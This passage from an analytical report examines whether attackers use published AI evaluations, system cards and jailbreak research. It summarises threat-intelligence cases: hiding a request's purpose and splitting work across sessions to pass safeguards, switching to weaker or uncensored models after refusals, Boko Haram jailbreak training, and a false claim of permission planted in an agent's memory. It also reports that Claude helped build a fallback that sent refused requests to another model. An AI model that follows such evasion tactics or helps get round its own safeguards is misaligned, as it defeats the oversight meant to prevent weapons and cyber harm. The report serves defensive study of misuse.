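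A file on VirusTotal should therefore not count as evidence of criminal use unless there is also a victim, a ransom demand or a server that criminals are known to control. Even when there is a victim, the attacker may have been a tester hired to break into the system. Talos examined 64 AI sessions from a Portuguese-speaking operator in Brazil who described the work as penetration testing and had a security report with a company's name on it. The sessions included about 1.9 million password guesses, none of them successful, and Talos found mixed evidence on whether clients had authorised everything the operator did.

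## Whether attackers use evaluation reports and system cards

Attackers can only read a system card or an evaluation write-up, so using one would leave different traces from running a program like PentAGI. These could include a passage pasted into a chatbot, a link on a forum or a document on a seized laptop.

No documented case of an attacker using an evaluation report or system card has come to light. This is based on threat reports from AI and security companies, the studies of criminal forums, published accounts of terrorist plots, and two web searches for malicious actors who cited such documents. The evidence does not include court files, police evidence or a systematic search of news archives, so a system card among the exhibits in a trial could easily have been missed.

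### The nearest cases

Criminals want to know how well new models resist jailbreaks, but they seem to ask each other rather than consult system cards. ZeroFox reports that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, a member of the forum Exploit asked whether anyone had tried to jailbreak them, and said that Telegram channels and bots sold cheap jailbreak prompts. The ReHub user who noticed Fable 5 within a day of its release wrote about its leaked system prompt. Nobody ZeroFox quotes from either forum mentions a system card.

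The forum members who discussed Claude Mythos Preview in April came closer to using a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes a "striking leap" in its scores on many benchmarks, and they were reacting to the same news. They had encountered a developer's claim about a dangerous ability, possibly at second hand, but could do little with it because Anthropic did not offer the model to the general public.

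The clearest case of attackers comparing safeguards involves the Chinese company Zhipu, which makes the GLM models. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's researchers used public collections of software flaws to write hacking puzzles, then tried to get leading American models to solve them so they could train their own model on the answers. They first tried Fable, but its safeguards made the answers much less useful, and they eventually gave up. They switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

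They could have learned that from a published comparison of safeguards, but the order of events suggests they learned it by trying. People who train models for a living probably read their competitors' system cards anyway, so these actors have likely seen some, though nobody has documented it.

Another company that was copying Claude ran its own test of Claude's safeguards. It sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to see which would make Claude reveal its full reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Its results were more specific and more current than anything a researcher would publish.

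### Five biology cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. As far as Anthropic knows, no company had published such evidence before. Anthropic withheld the institutions, the countries, most of the biological agents and the techniques. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim they meant harm.

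Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the situation "incredibly nuanced" in an interview quoted by The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. He did not know whether the research in the first case was meant for a weapon.

That case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military institute was to carry out the proposed research, which would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude.

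The platform's developers knew that their customers disliked Claude's refusals, so they built a fallback that sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model. They also wrote a test that failed if a request Claude would normally refuse reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developers described the task as reducing excessive refusals. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

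In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers block this subject on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help.

A system card would have been more useful to this researcher than to anyone else in the report, because system cards describe which safeguards a developer applies to each model and why. But a few refusals would have led the researcher to the same choice, and Anthropic does not say whether the choice was based on refusals or a system card.

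In the third case, a customer of a service that resold access to Claude had Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers did not block it, partly because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.

The other two cases concerned venoms and toxins. One researcher built a catalogue of venom molecules and a program to improve them, and said the aim was to find painkillers and other medicines. The other redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports.

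Anthropic mentions reading about risk for only one person in the five cases, the venom researcher. The researcher's work cited journal articles on how protein design can be used for good or harm, and some of those articles may well discuss AI design tools. But they are not tests of what a chatbot can do or how to get past its safeguards, and a conscientious scientist would cite them too.

Anthropic mentions no AI evaluation, system card or jailbreak paper in any of the five cases. This is weak evidence that the scientists had read none, since the company chose these cases as notable and left out many details. In a separate 30-day check, it found about 35 research projects associated with hostile states' institutions, most of them ordinary civilian science. It describes only a few of the researchers' conversations.

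### Six weapons cases

The same report covers six operations connected with conventional weapons. The people involved gave Claude a lot of outside material, so these cases show more about what they had been reading.

| Who | What they wanted | Outside material they used |
|---|---|---|
| A group in northern Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | An open-source autopilot |
| An actor probably linked to a Chinese defence manufacturer | A specification and a proposal of over 200 pages for a system to stop torpedoes | Public information on US Navy programmes |
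| Russian freelancers | Software for a swarm of attack drones | Ukrainian combat footage |
| A Chinese military researcher | Software for jamming radar and planning attacks on air defences | A second AI model on a private network |
| A Russian procurement manager | Suppliers and paperwork for goods with military uses | European export rules, sellers' prices |
| A Chinese defence-intelligence writer | Briefings on microwave and other directed-energy weapons | More than a dozen open and commercial databases |

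None of this material is AI safety research. The people in the first four cases needed engineering help in fields where they already had expertise and equipment. The Yemeni group, for example, test-fired a guided rocket and came back to Claude within hours to find out why the test had apparently failed.

The Yemeni group also hid the purpose of its software and split the work across many sessions, which got some requests past the safeguards. Both tactics match published attacks, but people who run secret weapons programmes are used to concealing what each piece of work is for. The Russian procurement manager did the same with suppliers, describing the buyer only as an unnamed research organisation.

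The intelligence writer is the case most relevant to system cards. The writer led a team of three, ranked public sources by credibility, and drafted formal requests asking a foreign military office to release documents. One of the weapons the writer asked about had become public only days earlier. Someone who follows foreign technology that closely could easily find and understand a system card. The case shows that states have such readers, although this one was interested in microwave weapons.

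Anthropic's researchers released new evaluations alongside the report, measuring how well models can engineer weapons and locate people from fragments of information. Nobody in the six cases could have read these evaluations before starting work. If weapons developers mention them in later cases, their exposure will be much easier to date than exposure to role play or other techniques that circulated for years.

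### How violent plotters choose a chatbot

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports that the more than 30 cases in the organisation's tracker involved at least 11 AI tools. The tracker covers mass violence as well as terrorism, so not all of the attackers had a political cause. It counts more than 70 linked deaths, but this does not mean that the attackers would have killed fewer people without AI.

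Counting the cases that involved each tool would give a better idea of how plotters choose. If most of them used ChatGPT, its popularity would be the obvious reason. If many used an obscure model that a published evaluation had just ranked as unsafe, it would be worth checking whether they had seen the ranking.

Individual cases suggest that plotters mostly use whichever chatbot they already know. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, lists five cases from 2025 in which extremists talked to a chatbot while planning violence, including a foiled plot in Singapore, the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs and the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas. In another case, a 16-year-old in Tira, Israel, allegedly consulted ChatGPT before trying to attack police officers, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI. DW, the German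 broadcaster, reports that a 16-year-old boy used ChatGPT to help write a manifesto before he stabbed classmates in Pirkkala, Finland.

Broekaert and Webber (2025) built a database of that year's plots for *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*. The plotters used freely available products to learn about subjects such as explosives and avoiding detection, to make pictures of the planned attack, and to refine their tactics in conversation. Someone who can get all this from a chatbot already on his phone has little reason to compare safety scores first. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, similarly argues that ordinary conversation is often enough.

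Some extremists are more organised. GNET (2026) observed members of the sovereign citizen movement, who deny that the law applies to them, exchanging prompts, sharing the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions, and working together on ways to get the answers they wanted. Other users ran Telegram channels that taught jihadists about AI, with lessons on encryption and avoiding surveillance. *ISIS's Adoption of Generative AI Tools* (Kozlowskyj, 2025) discusses a guide to AI that Islamic State's media arm issued in April 2025, which dealt with privacy and security. A table of refusal rates would be of little use to an extremist whose main worry is being identified.

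### Boko Haram's trainers

The best evidence on how an armed group learned to get around safeguards comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram in 57 sessions. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the former members described foreign jihadists who visited the group's camps between 2023 and 2025, gave selected commanders laptops, and taught them to write prompts and jailbreak chatbots. One training session had roughly 30 to 50 leaders and fighters.

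Both main factions then set up special units to use AI on behalf of their commanders, and ordinary fighters generally had no access. When a chatbot refused a request, members of these units asked the trainers for help or changed accounts. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that they also tried other models. All the tools they named were mainstream products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek.

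The jailbreaking at most matches published research, since nothing in these accounts shows where the trainers got their methods. If one of them had read an evaluation write-up, dozens of commanders could have benefited without knowing it existed, so interviews with former commanders could not reveal whether this happened. Interviewing a trainer or examining one of the laptops might reveal it.

The study does not claim that AI enabled any attack that would not otherwise have happened, though former members described stronger explosives and better coordination. Most of the AI use it covers was in 2024, so it may not show how well the same methods would work on today's models.

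### Do terrorists prefer cheap and simple technology?

Whether terrorists would consult technical documents depends partly on how they adopt new technology. Broekaert and Clarke draw on the theory of lethal empowerment, which holds that violent extremists adopt tools that are cheap, simple, easy to hide and available off the shelf. The man who drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025 had scouted the area with smart glasses and rented the truck through a peer-to-peer service, both of which were available to the public.

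CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that terrorist groups will rely overwhelmingly on commercial models and open-source tools, and that the effects will be cumulative rather than a sudden transformation. If so, most terrorists would have little use for system cards.

Hadley replies that a stripped open-weight model is exactly this kind of tool. One objection is that the largest models need far more computing power than a person has at home, but he points out that somebody could run one as a paid service in a country that tolerates it. Tech Against Terrorism is asking for safeguards where people distribute and test open models, not for a ban on them.

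So far, the known cases fit the general theory better than Hadley's version of it. Boko Haram had money, laptops and outside trainers, yet the former members named only mainstream chatbots. Opening an app is simpler than downloading and running a model, and a mainstream chatbot may also give better answers.

But users of stripped models are harder to observe, and some people are interested in them. GNET saw Islamic State supporters on the messaging platform Rocket.Chat discussing "dark" language models and asking how to use them. If AI companies' safeguards improve enough to frustrate people like Boko Haram's trainers, stripped models will become the simpler choice, and Hadley's forecast will look much more plausible.

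The Boko Haram study also weakens the claim that terrorist organisations are slow to adopt AI. The group had trainers, paid subscriptions and specialised units within about two years of ChatGPT's release. It took up a simple tool through personal contacts, and could have done so without any interest in technical literature.

### Why the record is nearly empty

The lack of recorded cases may be due to the documents leaving out whatever an attacker could use. Maple and colleagues withheld their prompts, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends publishing only high-level findings from biology tests. If that is the reason, the lack of cases shows that withholding works and doesn't prove that developers can safely publish more.

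Comparing cautious write-ups with more revealing ones would test this explanation. Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, published on 1 July 2026, is among the more revealing because it names the models that did worst and the subjects on which they refused least. It also reports how much claiming to be doing research raised the chance of an answer, so it partly describes a method for getting one.

The companies whose models came last could compare the number of terrorism-related requests they received before and after that date. A rise would not prove that attackers had read the benchmark, since news coverage or a new model release could also increase requests. A flat number would be reassuring about one of the riskiest kinds of evaluation write-up. It is too early to expect evidence from outside the companies, because police cases take months or years to become public and Anthropic's report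 covers activity only up to August.

Another explanation is that evaluation reports describe test results, and attackers can get better results by testing models themselves. The evidence for this is fairly good. The company that sent Claude 12,000 requests, the platform that tested its own fallback, and the Boko Haram units that moved from one chatbot to another all learned what worked by trying it. A published score is an average over someone else's questions, and the developer may have changed the model since.

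This explanation works less well for attackers who want to copy or steal a model. They need to know which model is worth the effort, and they can learn that directly from published results on hacking or reasoning tests, so capability scores may be more useful to them than safeguard scores. Zhipu targeted the hacking abilities of the leading American models shortly before releasing a new model of its own. Its staff could have chosen their targets from system cards, public leaderboards or their own use of the models.

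It is also possible that nobody has looked. Investigators at AI companies mostly report on tools, targets and accounts, while the terrorism databases record which chatbot a plotter used. But investigators notice what users read when it shows up in their conversations. Anthropic even reported that the extortionist who seemed to collect researchers' flaw reports claimed to have earned rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies he attacked. If banned users often pasted passages from system cards into Claude, Anthropic's investigators would probably have mentioned it.

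It would not be difficult to check whether attackers use these documents. An AI company could search the conversations of banned accounts for sentences from its own system cards, which are long and distinctive enough to recognise. A search of the CrimeBB forum collection for links to research papers could easily include the titles and addresses of the best-known cards and benchmarks. Neither search would find the reader most likely to study these documents carefully, a state analyst like the one who followed microwave weapons, unless he pasted their text into a chatbot.

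## What the evidence cannot see

Every source of evidence on whether attackers use safety research has gaps. For example, a state analyst could read a paper without the evidence showing it. Most of these gaps make attackers' use of the research look rarer than it is, but a few make it look more common.

### What AI companies see

AI companies see what users type, upload and have their agents fetch, but not what users read beforehand. Anthropic inferred from reused templates that the Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic had done most of his planning offline before prompting Claude. If he took any ideas from a paper, he probably did so then. Anthropic found him only after a tip from a group that investigates the Wagner mercenaries.

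Because pasted text does appear in the logs, this gap hides exposure more than traceable use.

It can also be hard to tell whether a conversation is malicious. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that a "meaningful share" of threat activity involves requests, such as editing code or translating a text, that could be innocent or abusive. Many published jailbreaks are designed to make a harmful request look ordinary. The better a borrowed method works, the less likely investigators are to notice it, so failed attempts are probably overrepresented in their cases.

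The 2026 essay *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* points out that attackers can also divide an operation among several companies' models. Each company then sees only part of it. Stolen keys also hide the attacker's identity.

Company records that rely on criminals' own accounts can overstate what those criminals did. OpenAI's main evidence for a romance scam it described in February 2026 was the scammers' own messages, which suggested hundreds of targets at a time and thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either figure. A hacker who exaggerated his methods to a chatbot would cause the same problem.

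The same report shows how little a company may learn after a refusal. ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the operation apparently went ahead without it. OpenAI knows this only because the same user had ChatGPT edit status reports that mentioned the operation. After a refusal, an attacker might start looking for published methods, but most users don't come back and tell the chatbot what they did next.

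### Models on private computers

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that after releasing a model's weights, a developer can no longer observe or trace how people use them. This matters here because uncensored models have the clearest link to published safety research, so the attackers most likely to benefit from that research are among the hardest to observe.

Schneier on Security's *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (2025) predicted that threat reports would give only a brief view of attackers, because attackers would be running their models locally within a year. That has only partly happened. AI companies still found plenty of serious misuse in 2026, although the Chinese operation in OpenAI's February report also used locally run models. *How Durable is Our Visibility* expects attackers to leave hosted models if open-weight ones become about as cost-effective,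 if safeguards become too restrictive, or if most attacks no longer need the best models. Better safeguards could therefore leave investigators with less evidence.

Private computers also keep records, and Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* draws on some of them. In these records, a Spanish-speaking attacker looked for weaknesses in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. When a model refused to help, he switched to an uncensored one, which helped him. His AI agent copied the database of at least one app, which had more than 1,300 users, and prepared a withdrawal of funds. If a company hosted the first model, the company's logs would have ended with the refusals.

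This is good evidence that an attacker used an uncensored model against real targets. Talos does not say who uncensored the model or how, so the case cannot be linked to research on refusal. Talos also sees only attackers careless enough to expose their files. More careful attackers may read more research, in which case this evidence understates how much attackers use it.

### People who talk on forums and people who don't

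Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the open forums they studied reveal little about invite-only groups, larger criminal organisations and people who communicate only in private. State hackers have even less reason to discuss their methods on open forums. Forum data therefore probably understate how much the most capable attackers use research.

Hughes and colleagues reply that if criminals had found something valuable, a market in related tools and services would normally have appeared on the forums. This is a good argument about methods that criminals want to sell, but a much weaker one about methods that a spy agency keeps to itself. The researchers also accept that some communities may have moved to Discord, Telegram and YouTube, and recommend studying social media and interviewing members. Interviews could reveal what members read but don't post about.

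### How cases come to be published

Anthropic picked notable cases for its September 2026 report. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers the 832 banned accounts, chosen because there was enough detail to classify them.

Choosing cases that are notable and recorded in detail should make research use easier to find. An unusual method from a paper would make a case more notable, and a detailed record is more likely to mention a paper. The lack of papers in Anthropic's chosen cases is therefore slightly better evidence against research use than the same lack in a random set would be.

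But investigators may not record what they were not looking for. Guru and colleagues summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE's ATT&CK, a catalogue of hacking techniques that has no category for where attackers learned them. They ran into a similar problem because ATT&CK also has no entries for some of the autonomous behaviour they consider most dangerous.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. According to the study, better detection may explain some of the rise. If AI companies began looking for published research in attackers' conversations, the number of known cases would probably also rise, even if attackers were using it no more than before.

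News-based collections have a different bias. According to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), the AI Incident Database favours visible or newsworthy incidents because it relies on media reports and public submissions. Journalists may report that a criminal used ChatGPT, but they hardly ever report where he found a jailbreak, so these collections understate the use of research.

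### Who gains from alarm or reassurance

Security companies sell protection, so they benefit when people are alarmed. Hughes and colleagues say that these companies have clear incentives to present small experiments as a major phenomenon in their reports. This bias exaggerates the threat in general, including how sophisticated attackers are. The reports are difficult to check because commercial threat data often come from a single provider, as *Kitten or Panda?* (2025) notes in a study of whether public databases describe hacking groups precisely enough to tell them apart.

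AI developers want customers to believe that safeguards work, so they have reason to emphasise refusals. But they can also benefit from alarm, because a model that sounds dangerous sounds capable. After Anthropic announced how many software flaws Claude Mythos Preview had found, observers argued about the company's motives.

None of these incentives is specifically about research papers. Developers and researchers who publish attacks have the most direct interest in whether attackers use papers. The researchers would like to think they have done no harm, and developers could blame a paper for a weakness in their own model. Anyone from either group who reports how often attackers use research should therefore also publish how they counted.

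### Evidence that arrives late

Hadley notes in CTC Sentinel that prosecutions lag behind events by months or years, so court records can provide almost no evidence yet about the use of papers from 2026. Many crimes also never reach the police. *How Durable is Our Visibility* cites a US Department of Justice finding that victims report only 15% of cybercrime. Both problems make malicious use of research, especially recent research, look rarer than it is.

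Detection delays also depend on who is watching. Mosk found that the first public evidence of attacks on Chinese companies' products came a median of 175 days after the flaw became public. For the large US firms with early access to Mythos Preview, it came on the day of publication. Mosk concludes that people observe attacks on Chinese products later, not less often. Anyone comparing the misuse of two chatbots after a few months could likewise mistake slow detection for low use.

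### Methods that lose their origin

Suppose that a researcher publishes a jailbreak method, a blogger explains it in plain language, a programmer builds it into a tool, and a criminal buys the tool. Each of them needs only the previous person's version. Suppose also that the blogger credits the paper 80% of the time, the programmer credits the blog 50% of the time, and the criminal reveals the tool's name to investigators 20% of the time. Then the share of uses that an investigator could follow back to the paper is:

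0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.08, or 8%

These invented numbers illustrate how moderate losses add up. Heretic is easy to trace to the research because its developers credit it, but someone who downloads a finished model may see only a file name.

Attackers increasingly trade methods in a form that hides their source. Hughes and colleagues saw forum users in 2026 requesting and advertising "skills", packages of written instructions that an AI agent loads and follows. A buyer can use a skill without understanding it. Talos describes a Russian-speaking fraudster who stored a false claim of permission in his AI tool's long-term memory, so it applied to every later session. Anyone who copied his set-up would also copy the trick, perhaps without noticing.

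When the origin of a technique is lost, research mostly looks less influential than it was, but it can also look more influential. If a hobbyist's prompt ends up in both a paper and a criminal tool, an analyst who knows the academic literature better than Discord may wrongly conclude that the tool got it from the paper.

### When a model supplies the method

Chatbots learn from public text, including research papers, and many can search the web. An attacker can tell one what he wants and receive a published method without knowing that it was published. *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts* (Hashemi, Zhong et al., 2026) showed that language models can read papers and propose harmful uses for their datasets, methods and tools.

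If the model searched for the method, its log may list the pages it opened. The French-speaking operator in the Talos report might have left such a list, but Talos recovered only his instructions and results, not his conversations.

If a model learned a method in training, there is no list of the papers it used. A model usually can't say reliably where it learned something, and it could also have worked out the method from general knowledge. Some uses of research therefore go undetected. Citations can also suggest uses that never happened if the model added them to a plan unprompted, as may have happened with the FortiGate attacker's plans.

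Models also make it harder to tell what difference a paper made. Withdrawing a paper does not remove it from models already trained on it. To estimate the paper's effect, researchers could compare models whose training data end shortly before and shortly after publication. If the method appears only in the later models' output, the paper or its retellings are a likely source. Later models also tend to be more capable, which could explain the difference, so the test would require many papers and several pairs of models.

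### When researchers withhold the useful part

Many researchers remove what attackers would find most useful. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate phones, masks harmful content where possible. Its data are available only to researchers who write in and state that they will use them for legitimate research. According to *How Durable is Our Visibility*, the maker of HexStrike AI also withheld parts of the tool out of concern that they would help attackers.

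People who worry that published research gives attackers a roadmap expect little misuse of a redacted paper because the useful part is missing, while doubters expect little misuse because they think attackers aren't interested. Seeing little misuse therefore hardly favours either view.

Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose someone thinks the two views are equally likely. For a redacted paper, the roadmap view gives a 95% chance that nobody will see any misuse, and the doubters' view gives 99%. If nobody does see any, the probability of the roadmap view falls to:

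0.95 / (0.95 + 0.99) ≈ 49%

For a paper that comes with working attack code, the roadmap view might give only a 60% chance of no sightings. Seeing none would then lower its probability to:

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.99) ≈ 38%

Research that was released in full is therefore much more informative, though the known examples support different conclusions. GCG's gibberish-like strings have not appeared in the published threat reports, which supports those who doubt that attackers use such research, but the refusal research led to thousands of uncensored models. HexStrike AI is an intermediate case because attackers used it even though parts were missing. Nobody can tell from those attacks how much more harm the complete version would have done.

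Redaction also affects the reports that might reveal misuse. Anthropic withheld most of the techniques in its five biology cases, so an outside reader could not tell whether any of the withheld ones came from a paper.

### What zero sightings can rule out

Suppose investigators examine *n* cases and find no use of published research. If the true share of cases with such use is *p*, and the cases are a random sample, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians often take as an upper limit the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

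(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. This formula assumes that investigators notice every use. If they notice each one only with probability *d*, the upper limit becomes:

*p* ≈ 3 / (*n* × *d*)

The table uses the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied. They did not check the accounts for use of published research, so the example only illustrates the arithmetic.

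| Chance of noticing each use (*d*) | Upper limit on the true share | Number of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36% | 3 |
| 0.05 | 7.2% | 60 |
| 0.01 | 36% | 300 |

If investigators would notice every use of research, finding none would be strong evidence that such use is rare. If they would notice only one use in a hundred, more than a third of the accounts could have used research even though none was found. If they would notice fewer than about 0.36% of uses, finding none would not rule out that every account had used research.

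A detection rate of 1% is not far-fetched, because several things have to go right before outsiders hear of a case. Suppose that 20% of uses leave a sign in the conversation, that investigators read the relevant part half the time and recognise it half the time, and that the company publishes 20% of what they recognise. Then:

*d* = 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01

The rate also depends on what the attacker took. An automatic search would find nearly every exact copy of a published prompt, so if none of the 832 accounts contained one, the upper limit for exact copying would be close to 0.36%. An attacker who took only the idea would be far harder to spot, and we might learn almost nothing from the same 832 accounts about how common that is.

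A company could lower the 36% limit to 3.6% by examining ten times as many accounts or by raising its detection rate from 1% to 10%. Raising the rate is probably easier, since the company already has the conversations. Examining more accounts would not help much with a method that investigators cannot recognise.

### Studies that could settle more

The simplest improvement would be for AI companies to record where attackers got their methods. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists attribution as one of five steps in its investigators' work, but there it means working out who was behind the activity. For each technique, the investigators could also note whether the user pasted it from a known text, had an agent fetch it, seemed to find it by trial and error, or left no clue. Counting the cases with no clue would show how often investigators had a chance of finding the source.

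No AI company seems to have proposed such a record publicly. Guru and colleagues are talking to MITRE about how ATT&CK should cover AI agents, and those discussions would be a natural place to propose one. It would help for a reason already seen in software security, where Bonhomme and Dulaunoy were able to find and correct large errors in their data because they had kept the source of every date.

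*How Durable is Our Visibility* proposes two projects. One is an exchange, set up by governments, where AI companies and cloud providers would pool signs of attacks by AI agents. It could reveal operations that attackers had split among several companies. The other is research on honeypots, decoy systems that attract attackers so that defenders can study them. Honeypots and similar traps supplied 875 of the 3,756 attack dates in Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's data. Neither project is designed to trace methods to papers, though both could collect evidence that would help do so.

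Researchers could count links to papers in the Cambridge forum archive without cooperation from AI companies, and a computer search would miss few of them. Nobody seems to have published such a count. If a search of all 175,290 threads in the extended data found no links, the upper limit on threads containing them would be about three. Counts of links to news articles and GitHub would help for comparison, because 50 links to papers would be many beside 100 links to GitHub but few beside 100,000.

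Timing studies could count uses of a jailbreak before and after a paper describes it, adapting Mosk's design for software flaws. That design separates attacks before publication from those in a fixed period afterwards, and treats the release of attack code as a separate event. The fixed period keeps older flaws from looking worse merely because attackers have had longer to use them.

Such a study would need to date events carefully. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that one catalogue had dated 11% of its entries by when the flaw became public, an error that makes attacks appear to start at publication. For 89 of 455 flaws, they could not tell whether the evidence of an attack or the fix came first, because both were dated the same day. Jailbreak researchers would have the same problem with a paper and a forum post from the same day. AI companies could do better by searching their logs for a method's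 distinctive features and publishing only daily totals.

The most useful comparison would be between methods researchers released and similar ones they withheld. Mitra and Ransbotham did something like this for software flaws, but nobody seems to have done it for AI safety research. The papers reviewed in *Recognition Without Mitigation* offer a starting point, because half of them (27) released code or prompts. With so few papers, finding no misuse in the released group would still leave an upper limit of about 11% on the rate of misuse, even if every case were detected.

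Researchers also tend to withhold what they consider most dangerous, so the released methods may be less attractive to attackers. A simple comparison of released and withheld methods would then make publication look safer than it is. When researchers withhold details for a fixed period, an observer could instead compare misuse of the same method before and after the details come out. For low-risk methods, a conference could also choose at random which authors release their code immediately and which wait six months. That would show whether releasing code brings misuse forward, but nobody could responsibly run the experiment on the most dangerous methods, which matter most.
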